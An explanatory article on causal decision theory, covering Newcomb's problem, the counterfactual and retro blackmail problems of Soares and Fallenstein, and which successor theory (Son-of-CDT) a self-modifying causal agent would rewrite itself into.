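# Threats based on predicting how a causal agent will rewrite itself

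## Causal decision theory, self-modification and threats

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Some of its hardest cases involve another party who can predict the choice. In one such case, a blackmailer wants to exploit a computer program. On Monday the blackmailer reads the program's code and predicts how the program will respond to a threat, allowing for any changes it makes to itself in the meantime. On Tuesday the program can rewrite itself to refuse every demand. Nothing it does on Tuesday can change Monday's prediction. But the blackmailer predicts well, so if the program does rewrite itself, the blackmailer will have foreseen this and will make no threat. Should the program treat the prediction as fixed and consider only what the rewrite will cause from then on?

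People who answer yes to that question usually rely on causal decision theory (CDT). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, describes CDT as the modern academic standard but argues against it.

### Choosing by causal effects

Under CDT an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent lists the outcomes an act might have and gives each a number, its utility, for how good it would be. It weights each utility by the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent intervened and performed the act, and adds up the results:

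EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is the act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. The term do(*a*) marks an intervention, in which the agent sets the act to *a* rather than merely learning that *a* happened. A causal agent, one that chooses by CDT, picks the act with the highest total.

The difference between setting and learning matters whenever two things are correlated but neither causes the other. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss a standard example in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Learning that a woman smokes makes it more likely that she has the lesion and will get cancer, but making her smoke would not. Evidential decision theory, CDT's older rival, uses the probability of cancer given that she smokes. In its simplest form, it recommends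 that she not smoke, even though she would enjoy it and it would do her no harm. A causal agent in her place would smoke, because smoking does not affect whether she gets cancer.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined interventions precisely, using a graph with a node for each variable, including the agent's act, and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Evaluating an act means removing every arrow into the act's node, setting the node to that act, and recomputing the probabilities of everything downstream. The result is a causal counterfactual, in which only the act and its effects change and everything else keeps the probability it had before. In the smoking case, this removes the arrow from lesion to smoking, so the lesion is equally probable whether or not the agent smokes.

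*Causal decision theories*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, gives the same instruction in physical terms. The agent takes the universe as it will exist at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forwards. Past events, including any predictions already made, stay fixed. Someone must first draw the graph, however, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that it is not obvious how to pick out a single "act" node in a machine made of transistors, especially one that runs on several computers at once.

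### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

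In the causal graph, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff. Intervening on the act cuts it off from the predisposition. The contents of the box do not lie downstream of the act, so the probability *p* that the million is there is the same for both options. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes, the probability of the million given an intervention to one-box is just its unconditional probability. The sums are then short:

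- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* may be, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

One might worry that this proves too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a student who argues that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. His mistake is to hold fixed something that studying would change. The two-boxer's argument has the same shape, but causal decision theorists regard it as sound, because nothing the agent does now will change what is in the box. David Lewis's version of CDT makes the point explicit. His agent divides the possibilities into hypotheses *K* about how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does, and computes

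EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*K* and *a*).

In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses are "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", and their probabilities do not vary with the act.

Two-boxers nevertheless do badly. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box get $990,000 on average, and agents who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theorists usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because the predictor gave one-boxers a better pair of boxes and they then passed up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what she expects people to take, not to how they reason, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

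### Rewriting before the code is read

Both camps agree that an agent should rewrite itself to take one box if it can do so before the predictor reads its code. A rewrite is a change to the agent's own decision procedure that binds its later choices. CDT now evaluates the rewrite, which causally affects the prediction. If the agent rewrites itself to take one box, the predictor will read the new code and probably fill the box, so the agent can expect $990,000. If it leaves itself alone, it will later take both boxes, the predictor will probably foresee this, and the agent can expect $11,000. CDT therefore values the rewrite at $979,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that a causal agent "would leap" at the chance. With these sums, the rewrite pays as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

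If the causal agent received the same offer an hour after the predictor had filled the boxes, it would decline, because the rewrite would then cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing. In the lesion case, it would refuse at any time to make a binding promise to give up smoking, because no promise affects the lesion.

Writers disagree about whether this counts against CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is itself irrational. Under CDT, preparing for a problem and facing it are separate acts, each evaluated by its effects at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice if its followers should abandon it at the first opportunity. This matters for threats because a causal agent will change itself when it sees a causal benefit in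 doing so, and anyone who wants to predict its later behaviour has to predict that change too. The procedure it would choose to rewrite itself into is called Son-of-CDT.

### What makes a demand a threat

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a threat as announcing an action that would harm the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. In their example, a business rival announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertising unless her target leaves the local market. If he refuses and she goes ahead, she has wasted her money and made him worse off. A thief who would take the goods anyway is not making a threat in this sense, because he gains from taking them even if no one gives in.

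Carrying out a threat hurts both sides, and making one benefits the threatener only if the victim yields. Ellsberg (1968) modeled this as a small game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture. The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. Punishing usually harms the threatener or is irrational, so the threat is hard to make believable. One remedy Ellsberg lists is for the threatener to bind himself irrevocably to carrying it out.

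Soares and Fallenstein build that remedy into a case they call counterfactual blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, then activates unless the agent has paid the researcher $100 million. The researcher therefore never has to decide whether to punish the agent, only whether to release the virus, and that decision depends on whether the agent will pay.

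The researcher gains $100 million from release if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. A risk-neutral person would go ahead if the chance of payment were above 60%, but this researcher is very risk-averse, so he waits until he is quite sure the agent will pay. Less favourable stakes require more certainty. In a similar case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the blackmailer stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000, so the threat loses money on average unless the chance of refusal is below about one in a thousand.

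A causal agent that finds the virus already released will pay, because it cannot undo the release and would lose $100 million by paying but $150 million by refusing. The researcher can see this in the agent's code, so he releases the virus. If the agent had known in time that someone was about to steal its code, it would have installed a patch that made it refuse the demand, just as it patched itself before Newcomb's predictor arrived. It would even have paid for the opportunity to do so.

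### Conditional and unconditional threateners

The patch works because the researcher is a conditional threatener, meaning that he threatens only if he expects payment. An unconditional threatener makes the threat whatever he expects the victim to do. The blackmailer in *The Blackmail Equation*, an online account of a model of Yudkowsky's, needs no elaborate computation. He credibly commits to revealing a countess's affair unless she pays. Such a blackmailer might threaten everyone he meets, without first working out who is likely to resist.

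Both kinds of threatener may be equally committed to carrying out a threat once they have made it, but they differ in what leads them to make it. A conditional threatener who forecasts accurately leaves a known refuser alone, so refusal costs nothing. An unconditional threatener with the same virus makes the threat regardless, and the agent loses $150 million if it refuses or $100 million if it pays. Suppose an agent must decide whether to adopt the patch before anyone reads its code, and that a fraction *u* of the threateners it might meet are unconditional. With the patch, it expects to lose $150 million × *u*. Without the patch, it expects to lose $100 million, because both kinds of threatener will target an agent that pays. The patch is better if fewer than two thirds of the threateners are unconditional, so the value of a policy of refusing threats depends on which threateners the agent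 is likely to meet, even if it can make the policy known.

### How to forecast a program

A conditional threatener needs to predict the target's response, and programs are unusually easy to predict for anyone who has the code, since only the code and the inputs determine their behaviour. The most direct method is to run the code. The researcher tells a copy of the agent that the virus is loose and watches whether the copy pays. If the agent may rewrite itself first, the researcher has to start the copy earlier. He gives it the same news and the same chance to rewrite itself that the real agent will get, lets it finish, and then presents the demand to the resulting program. When the code is deterministic and the inputs match, the copy and the agent must do the same thing, although neither influences the other.

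Running the agent's code can fail to produce a prediction. If the agent decides by simulating the researcher while the researcher decides by simulating the agent, each simulation contains another and neither finishes. The researcher might instead prove a theorem about the code, for instance that it returns "pay" on every input of a certain kind. A proof can cover many situations at once without tracing every step of the program, but no general method will find one for every program.

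The threatener often doesn't need to run a copy of the agent. Someone who recognises that the code implements CDT, and who knows the payoffs, can work out that the agent will pay because $100 million is less than $150 million. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise allow the predictor in Newcomb's problem to use a mental model, a page of notes or a full simulation. They compare predictor and agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they are computing the same sum. The prediction can also be imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know an agent's workings well enough to predict it correctly 90% of the time, and they argue that this is enough to put the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem.

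Each of these methods can start from the agent's original code and reach a conclusion about a rewritten program that does not exist yet. Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem relies on this, because the researcher steals the code before the agent can install the patch and forecasts whether it will. In a causal graph, the patch is downstream of the theft and has no arrow to the forecast, so installing it cannot affect the forecast, just as one-boxing cannot affect the prediction after the predictor has left.

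Under logical decision theories, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts it. Such an agent treats the forecast as depending on its choice, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay a conditional threatener whose forecasts are accurate enough.

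## The retro blackmail problem and what a causal agent holds fixed

Soares and Fallenstein devised the retro blackmail problem to show that programmers can't rely on a causal agent to repair the flaws in CDT by rewriting itself. The problem describes a weakness that the agent would leave in place even if it could remove it without giving anything up. A capable program does have good reason to improve how it makes decisions, and a causal agent will patch itself against counterfactual blackmail if it gets the chance before anyone reads its code. The problem first appeared in a 2014 technical report, and a conference on artificial general intelligence accepted a shorter version of the paper for its 2015 meeting.

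### The order of events

Retro blackmail has the same virus and the same stakes as counterfactual blackmail, but the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself after the theft of its code. Events run in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, may install the patch.
3. The researcher decides whether to release the virus. He knows about the agent's chance to patch itself and allows for it.
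4. If the virus is loose, the agent either pays $100 million to stop it or refuses, and refusal costs each side $150 million.

In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher only has to work out how the program he has will respond to the virus. In retro blackmail, he also has to work out whether that program will still be running when he makes his demand. A patched agent will refuse and an unpatched causal agent will pay, so he can predict the response once he knows whether the agent will have patched itself.

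Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should clearly take the chance to patch itself. If it is the kind of program that will do so, the researcher can deduce this from the original code and does not release the virus, so the agent loses nothing. A causal agent does not patch itself. The researcher deduces this and releases the virus, and the agent pays.

The researcher makes his decision after the agent rewrites itself, but the rewrite can't influence him because he never looks at the agent again. Everything he knows about it comes from the code he took at the start, and changing the running program doesn't change his copy.

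Soares and Fallenstein's argument requires that the researcher learn nothing new about the agent between the theft and the release, though they do not discuss variants in which he does. If he inspected the agent again before deciding, or if the agent could send him convincing proof of the patch, the rewrite would have a causal effect on his decision. A causal agent would then install the patch at once to save itself $100 million, and would even pay for a way to get the proof to him.

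### The causal graph

The graph has six nodes: the original code, the forecast, the rewrite, the release of the virus, the payment and the agent's payoff. The original code has an arrow to the forecast, because the researcher reasons from that code, and another to the rewrite, because the code determines whether the agent patches itself. The forecast has an arrow to the release. The payment has arrows from the release, without which the agent faces no demand, and from the rewrite, which determines how the agent responds. The release and the payment both have arrows to the payoff.

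No sequence of arrows leads from the rewrite to the release, and the two are connected only through their common ancestor, the original code. When a causal agent intervenes on the rewrite, it cuts this connection, so the probability that the forecast is "patched" is the same for every option the agent considers. The graph has the same shape as that of Newcomb's problem, with the original code in place of the agent's predisposition and the release of the virus in place of the contents of the box.

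A causal agent holds fixed everything that its act does not cause, which can include future events as well as past ones. When the agent decides whether to patch itself, the researcher has not yet released the virus and may not even have made his forecast, since he could leave the code unread until the morning of his decision. The agent must still treat the forecast as beyond its influence, because the forecast depends only on the original code, and the agent can no longer change the code the researcher has.

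Retro blackmail also differs from counterfactual blackmail in that the agent has observed no virus when it rewrites itself. In counterfactual blackmail, the causal agent pays because the virus is already loose, so one might blame its trouble on giving in too easily to a fact it has just observed.

### What the patch is worth to a causal agent

The agent may or may not patch itself, and the forecast may be "patched" or "unpatched", so there are four combinations. The agent's payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

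| | Forecast is "patched" | Forecast is "unpatched" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | 0 | −150 |
| Agent does not install it | 0 | −100 |

If the forecast is "patched", the researcher does not release the virus, and the agent loses nothing whether or not it is patched. If the forecast is "unpatched", he releases the virus. A patched agent then refuses to pay and suffers the full damage, while an unpatched agent pays.

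Soares and Fallenstein score the outcomes this way, at 0, −100 and −150, but do not write out the expected values. Let *q* be the probability that the forecast is "patched". For a causal agent, *q* is the same in both rows of the table.

- Patch: *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × (−150) = −150(1 − *q*)
- No patch: *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × (−100) = −100(1 − *q*)

The agent therefore expects to lose $50(1 − *q*) million more if it patches itself than if it does not. When *q* is 0.5, it expects to lose $75 million with the patch and $50 million without it. When *q* is 0.9, the expected losses are $15 million and $10 million.

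The gap is widest when *q* is zero, meaning the agent is certain the researcher expects no patch. The agent would then give up almost $50 million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein write that a causal agent that knows retro blackmail is coming "might pay a significant sum" to avoid being patched, and a footnote puts the sum at $49 million for an agent with this certainty. By its own estimate, paying that much leaves the agent $1 million better off than being patched. The agent would pay less as *q* rises, and if it thought both forecasts equally likely, it would pay up to $25 million.

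When *q* is one, the researcher is certain not to release the virus, so the patch makes no difference. Leaving the patch out therefore weakly dominates installing it, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. This makes the case against the patch a little weaker than the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the second box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor has done.

A causal agent could get out of trouble through the tie only if it had no doubt at all that it would patch itself. Suppose that it knows the researcher's forecasts are perfect and is certain that it will patch itself. It must then be certain that the forecast is "patched", so *q* is one, and CDT permits the patch. If it is instead certain that it will not patch itself, *q* is zero, and leaving the patch out is better by $50 million. Both outlooks are consistent, and Soares and Fallenstein claim only that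 the agent could consistently hold the second. At a *q* of 0.999, the patch already has an expected cost of $50,000. Even at a *q* of one, an installation fee of a dollar would make a causal agent leave it out.

The result holds for other stakes too. If the demand is *d* and the damage is *h*, patching looks worse by (*h* − *d*)(1 − *q*). An unpatched causal agent pays only when *h* is greater than *d*, so patching looks bad against exactly the threats that would work on the agent. It also looks worse as the threatened damage grows. If the virus would cost the agent $500 million and the demand stayed at $100 million, an agent with a *q* of zero would pay almost $400 million to stay unpatched.

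### What patched and unpatched agents receive

If the researcher's forecasts are perfect, two of the four combinations in the table never occur. The researcher always forecasts "patched" for a patched agent, which loses nothing, and "unpatched" for an unpatched agent, which loses $100 million. The causal agent turns down the patch to avoid a $150 million loss that no patched agent ever suffers. If it has also spent $49 million to keep the patch out, it loses $149 million in all.

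Patched agents can do better than unpatched ones even if the forecasts are imperfect. Suppose the researcher is right about each kind of agent with probability *a*, and releases the virus whenever he forecasts "unpatched". Patched agents then lose $150(1 − *a*) million on average and unpatched agents lose $100*a* million, so patched agents do better whenever *a* is above 60%. At 90%, patched agents lose $15 million and unpatched agents lose $90 million.

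These averages use the same payoffs as the causal agent's sums and differ only in the probability of the forecast. The averages use a high probability of "patched" for agents that patch themselves and a low one for agents that do not. The causal agent uses a single *q* for both, because installing the patch would not cause the forecast. It can accept that the averages are accurate about how the two kinds of agent fare and still reject them as a basis for its choice.

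Soares and Fallenstein blur this a little when they have the causal agent say that the choices of the researcher's copy are "independent of my own". A causal agent need not believe that. It may know that the copy runs the same code on the same inputs and will make the same choice, so that the two choices are completely dependent in the ordinary sense of probability. CDT requires the agent to leave this dependence out when it works out the effects of an act. If this is a mistake, it is about which facts should count in a decision, and teaching the agent more about the researcher would not correct it.

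### Why an earlier chance does not help

Soares and Fallenstein claim that giving a causal agent an earlier chance to rewrite itself does not help in retro blackmail. Their agent would decline to install the patch even if it could do so before the researcher had obtained anything. In counterfactual blackmail, by contrast, the agent avoids the problem if it can rewrite itself before the theft.

This is because the researcher reads the *original* code. Suppose the programmers archive a copy of the agent in January, and in March the agent considers installing the patch. In June the researcher steals the January copy and works out from it what the agent has become. The agent's decision comes before the theft, but it doesn't change the archived copy, so it cannot affect what the researcher concludes. The graph still has no path from the rewrite to the release, and the calculation is the same as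 before.

In March the causal agent considers two cases, shown as the two columns of the table. The program that the researcher will later reconstruct from the January code either will patch itself or won't. If it will, the researcher will leave the agent alone whatever the agent does now. If it won't, the researcher will release the virus, and the agent will be better off if it is still free to pay. The agent concludes that patching itself can't help and might hurt.

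The objection that the agent has left it too late therefore applies from the moment it first runs. Only someone who acts before the original code exists can affect the forecast by changing the agent. A programmer who followed CDT and foresaw the blackmail would build the refusal into the January version, because her choice of code would help cause the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about counterfactual blackmail, where a programmer following CDT would build an agent that refuses, even though an agent following CDT pays once it faces the virus. In retro blackmail, the programmer and the program can have the same goals and the same beliefs about the researcher, yet under CDT the programmer should include the patch and the program should not adopt it.

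A causal agent with an early warning could also delete the January version from the archive or overwrite it with a patched one. If the researcher would then have to read the current code, either act would change his forecast, and CDT would recommend it. The agent is willing to defend itself, but it looks for defences that physically affect the researcher's evidence, and it has none if he already has the January code.

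Soares and Fallenstein also test a more ambitious repair, called policy selection. The agent compares complete plans, each of which gives a response to everything it might observe, and follows the best one, rather than waiting to see what happens and then picking the best act. They argue that a version of CDT with this feature refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail, even after the virus is loose, just as it would have bound itself to do before the theft.

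The same version of CDT pays in retro blackmail. It judges plans by their causal effects, and no plan the agent adopts after it starts running affects a forecast made from its original code. "Refuse if the virus appears" is worth −150(1 − *q*), and "pay if the virus appears" is worth −100(1 − *q*), just as in the choice about the patch. The agent still pays even though its observations no longer sway it, so the fault Soares and Fallenstein complain of must lie in how it treats the forecast.

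### Whether the example cheats

Soares also took the argument against CDT to wider audiences. In September 2014, as MIRI's *Nate Soares’ talk* (2014) records, he spoke at Purdue University on why the current understanding of rational choice is not good enough for superintelligence. One reader of his lectures and articles suspected that the blackmail example broke the rules, because the adversary seemed to go back in time. By simulating the agent as it was before it improved itself, he could force it not to make the improvement. The reader compared this with cases that Yudkowsky had set aside in his work on timeless decision theory, in which an adversary responds to the agent's algorithm and no agent can do well, since the adversary is free to penalise it for the way it thinks.

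Soares replied that the adversary only predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction, so the agent remains free to install the patch. It declines because, by its own theory, the patch has no upside and a possible downside. In Soares's view, a causal agent "concludes that it's already too late (even though it isn't)".

He then distinguished this weakness from others that a causal agent would repair. He compared it with a trade between an agent and an exact copy of itself, in which each does best by keeping its own token but both do better if both hand theirs over. A causal agent that sees such a trade coming will bind itself to hand over its token, because it can still affect what its copy will do. Once the copy exists, the agent sees no reason to change. Retro blackmail puts the agent in this later position from the start, so it will never recognise the weakness.

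The charge of unfairness has more force against other examples. *Why isn’t the following decision theory optimal?*, an online post, includes a hypothetical AI that punishes any agent that treats its choices as settling the results of abstract computations, whatever the agent does. Someone could invent such a penalty for any theory, so it counts against none. The blackmailing researcher, like Newcomb's predictor, responds to what he expects the agent to do, not to how it reasons. He looks at the code only because it is good evidence of whether the agent will pay.

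The agent's original code had already determined that it would not patch itself, but the same is true of every choice a deterministic program makes, including its choice to pay once the virus is loose. Determinism therefore gives no special reason to say that the agent never had a real chance to patch itself. Soares and Fallenstein raise this difficulty at the start of their paper, where they ask what it could mean for such a program to have alternatives. Any theory that advises programs needs some notion of what would happen if the program did something it will not in fact do, and the retro blackmail problem requires nothing more.

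Soares's reply is less decisive on whether it really is too late. In the causal sense it is, since nothing the agent does can change the forecast. When he says it isn't, he means that the agent's deliberation and the researcher's forecast come from the same code, so the researcher doesn't threaten an agent whose deliberation ends in a patch. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still ask why it is a reason to install the patch. The example is fair, but it takes a further argument to show that the causal agent's choice is a flaw.

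The online post's writer had hoped to avoid the whole dispute with a simple rule he called Nameless Decision Theory. Under this rule, an agent should do whatever a causal agent would have wanted to commit to if it had known it would end up in its present situation. A commenter objected that an agent who *knows* it will be blackmailed would commit to paying. The writer agreed and reworded the rule so that the earlier agent only considers the blackmail as a possibility. The revised rule gives the desired answer in counterfactual blackmail, and he believed it also did so in retro blackmail, since the agent would act as though it had committed itself before the researcher got the code.

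Soares answered that a causal agent would make no such commitment. It would decline even if it could bind itself before the theft, for the same reasons the agent in March declined. So an agent that does what a causal agent would have wished to commit to will pay. The writer then moved the imagined commitment back to before the agent existed, and if necessary before the beginning of the universe. This does make the rule work in retro blackmail, because a commitment made before anyone wrote the original code would have influenced that code and therefore the forecast.

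Soares conceded that the trick often works, but only where the connection that the causal agent ignores came from a common cause. He described two alien species that each build an AI in regions so distant that no signal has ever passed between them. The AIs later meet and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their decision procedures might still match, even though no earlier commitment would have affected both. The writer still thought that the AIs should defect unless they could inspect each other's code and find it identical.

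## What a causal agent would rewrite itself into

A causal agent turns down the patch when someone offers it on its own. It might still come to refuse blackmail if it replaced CDT with a complete new theory that implies refusing. That depends on which successor it would choose if it could write any program.

### The case for replacing CDT outright

Suppose a causal agent starts running at 6:00 one morning and considers the problems it might meet. Some predictors will read its code later that day, so it has the usual causal reason to become a one-boxer, which is worth $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. At 7:00 it replaces CDT with a theory that takes one box.

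Another predictor, Omega, read the agent's original code at 6:59. Omega foresaw that the agent would rewrite itself, so it predicted one-boxing and put the million in the box. The agent gets the million even though it rewrote itself a minute too late to affect the reading.

The example comes from a LessWrong discussion under Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Timeless decision theory is the forerunner of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky's paper *Timeless Decision Theory* presents it as an extension of causal models that treats the decision-maker as a computation that may be correlated with others. In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky claimed that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would arrive only at "a crippled and inelegant form" of the theory.

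One reader disagreed, arguing that the late start should do no harm because Omega, by hypothesis, knows at 6:59 that the agent will change at 7:00 and take one box from then on. The reader added that everyone who follows timeless decision theory once followed something else, so a person who came to follow it as an adult has made the same kind of change as the program. Another objection in the discussion was that it seems harsh to hold an agent's flaws against it while it is still being built.

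Relying on a causal agent to rewrite itself also has a practical appeal, because CDT is easy to state and nobody has a complete formal account of the theories meant to replace it. If the agent would find the better theory for itself, its programmers could start with CDT, which they know how to write. In the discussion *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*, Mitchell Porter considered Newcomb's problem an exceptional situation with an artificial incentive to abandon CDT. He thought a causal agent able to rewrite itself could deal with most such situations.

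### A thousand dollars for an exception

The reply to the reader was that the agent would not adopt the new theory whole. At 7:00 it can write a successor that always takes one box, or it can add an exception clause: go back to the old procedure if the predictor read the code before 7:00. Let *p* be the probability that Omega, having read the code at 6:59, filled the box. Nothing the agent writes at 7:00 causes any change in that box, so *p* is the same for both successors:

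- Without the exception: *p* × $1,000,000
- With the exception: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Against a predictor who reads the code after 7:00, both successors take one box and expect the same $990,000. By the causal agent's estimate, the exception therefore never costs anything, and it gains $1,000 whenever the predictor read the code before 7:00. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting such a predictor, the exception is worth $10.

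A predictor who is right 99% of the time can foresee the clause as well as the rest of the rewrite. When she reads the code at 6:59, agents with the clause average $979,000 less than agents without it, even though the agent expects the clause to gain it $1,000.

The extra $1,000 gives an agent following plain CDT a motive to write the exception, though the reader had claimed that even this agent would have none. The thought "Omega knows I will change my code" could give the agent a reason to leave the clause out, but an agent that gave weight to this thought would already be following something like timeless decision theory and would take one box without any rewrite. Omega's foresight explains why an agent that changed completely would get rich, but a causal agent can't use it as a reason to change completely.

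### Choosing a theory or choosing decisions

The reader then identified the source of the disagreement. CDT in its usual form has no account of self-modification, so anyone who discusses the subject has to add one. The reader had assumed that the old procedure chooses a general theory and leaves the new procedure to make its own decisions, while the other side had assumed that the old procedure chooses the new one's decisions case by case. The reader allowed that case-by-case choice might be truer to the spirit of CDT but preferred choosing a general theory, partly because it gives better results. The exchange ended with the reader suggesting that the matter needed a more precise language than English.

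We can get some of that precision by specifying which decision theories the agent can choose from. Suppose the only options are CDT and a theory that always takes one box. By the agent's own estimate, switching loses $1,000 for each predictor who read the code before the rewrite and gains $979,000 for each who reads it afterwards. The agent therefore switches if it expects more than one late reader for every 979 early ones. With only these two options, a predictor who reads the code at 6:59 and understands the choice will correctly foresee the switch and fill the box.

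If the agent is also offered a third option, the same theory with the exception, it chooses that one, because it does as well as the unrestricted theory against late readers and, by the agent's estimate, $1,000 better against early ones. Agents without the exception get better results on average, but the agent does not accept those averages as a guide to its choice, so they give it no reason to remove the third option.

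A programmer who foresaw all this could build a program that can only exchange one complete theory for another. That might work, but the programmer would have fixed the flaw before the original code existed. An agent that can freely edit its own code can also add exceptions to it, and a causal agent has a reason to do so. The case-by-case account therefore better describes unrestricted self-modification, and anyone who expects a wholesale change must explain what prevents the agent from adding an exception.

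### Son-of-CDT

Soares and Fallenstein state as a general rule that a causal agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will bind itself to do, from then on, whatever would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. The resulting agent does well in all Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* but still does badly in those that began before it.

*Son of CDT*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, places the same successor between a causal agent and an updateless one. Son-of-CDT acts as if it controls whatever is both logically correlated with its choice and causally downstream of its creation. It takes one box if a predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if she examined the original causal agent and worked out what successor it would write.

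Under Arbital's rule, the successor pays in retro blackmail because the researcher's forecast, which uses code he took before the rewrite, isn't downstream of the rewrite. This agrees with Soares and Fallenstein's result. A commenter who answered "No" to Porter's question in *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough* said instead that the successor reasons updatelessly about decisions other people make after the rewrite and causally about those they make before it. That rule wrongly implies that the successor would refuse to pay, because the researcher decides whether to release the virus after the rewrite.

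Later rewrites do not move the dividing line. Suppose the causal agent writes a successor on Monday, and that successor writes another on Friday. If a predictor read the first successor's code on Wednesday, the second successor will take one box against her. If the first successor had moved the line to Friday, the second would have taken both boxes. The first successor would count that as a loss, because it treats her forecast as something its choices control. It therefore keeps the line at Monday, and every further successor inherits that line, including the readiness to take both boxes against anyone who relied on the original code.

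An old backup, like the archived January copy, still leaves the agent open to blackmail no matter how long ago the agent rewrote itself. A blackmailer may prefer such a backup to the current program.

### The copied agent

Soares and Fallenstein explain why the line appears with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its copy, much like the token trade in Soares's reply. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. An agent that defects while the other cooperates gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Events run in this order:

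1. At *t* = 1, the agent may rewrite itself.
2. At *t* = 2, someone copies it.
3. At *t* = 3, each of the two programs may rewrite itself.
4. At *t* = 4, they play.

At *t* = 1, a causal agent sees that its copy will inherit any changes it makes to itself. If it stays as it is, both programs will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. It therefore rewrites itself, and would give up almost a whole point for the chance to do so.

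Suppose it misses that chance. At *t* = 3, the two programs are causally separate, and each assigns some fixed probability *p* to the other cooperating. Cooperation is worth 2*p* and defection 2*p* + 1, so neither program rewrites itself to cooperate, and each gets 1. They are still running the same code on the same inputs, so if one had rewritten itself to cooperate, the other would have too.

Soares and Fallenstein accept the causal answer in a similar case. If an outsider can edit one of the programs after the copying without affecting the other, the outsider should make that program defect. At *t* = 3 the causal agent evaluates its own rewrite as though it were such an outside edit. They think this is the mistake, because the copy is going through the same deliberation.

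The agent wants the same things at *t* = 1 and *t* = 3, yet it ranks cooperation differently. Soares and Fallenstein say that its "optimization target", the combination of its preferences and its way of constructing counterfactuals, has drifted. In the agent's counterfactuals at *t* = 1, the copy's later choice varies with the rewrite, but at *t* = 3 that choice is held fixed. The agent at *t* = 1 can foresee the drift and, by its present standard, would lose a point from it, so it prevents the drift. Son-of-CDT is the result of a causal agent locking in its counterfactuals as they stand at the moment of rewriting.

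When a causal agent rewrites itself, it fixes its current judgments about what it can influence, so its successor inherits any omissions in them. If someone had copied the agent at *t* = 0, before it could change, then at *t* = 1 the original and the copy would each write a successor that treats the other's choice as beyond its influence. The two successors would defect against each other and get 1 each, and no later rewrite would seem worthwhile to either. The exception clause arises in the same way, since at 7:00 the agent already regards the forecast made from its 6:59 code as fixed.

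A causal decision theorist can deny that drift is a defect, because the agent really can affect less at *t* = 3 than it could at *t* = 1, and a theory based on effects should reflect that. The instability is also not unique to CDT, since Soares and Fallenstein find something similar in evidential decision theory. Their argument is stronger as a warning to programmers who hope to let the agent choose its own decision theory. An agent judges proposed improvements by its current counterfactuals, so it has no reason to replace them merely because someone else thinks they are wrong.

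Training can change a system's reasoning without the system choosing the change. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that reinforcement learning on dilemmas between identical copies made the language model Kimi K2.6 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. It also reports that 24 benchmark answers switched from evidential to causal, while 2 switched the other way. The training scored each response relative to others in the same batch, so defecting never scored below average. The result is therefore no evidence about what a causal agent would choose to become.

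### Whatever pays best

One might object that Son-of-CDT describes only one possible successor. A causal agent rewrites itself into whatever kind of agent it expects to have the best effects, which depends on its surroundings. If it expected a powerful being to reward agents that choose their options in alphabetical order, it would become one.

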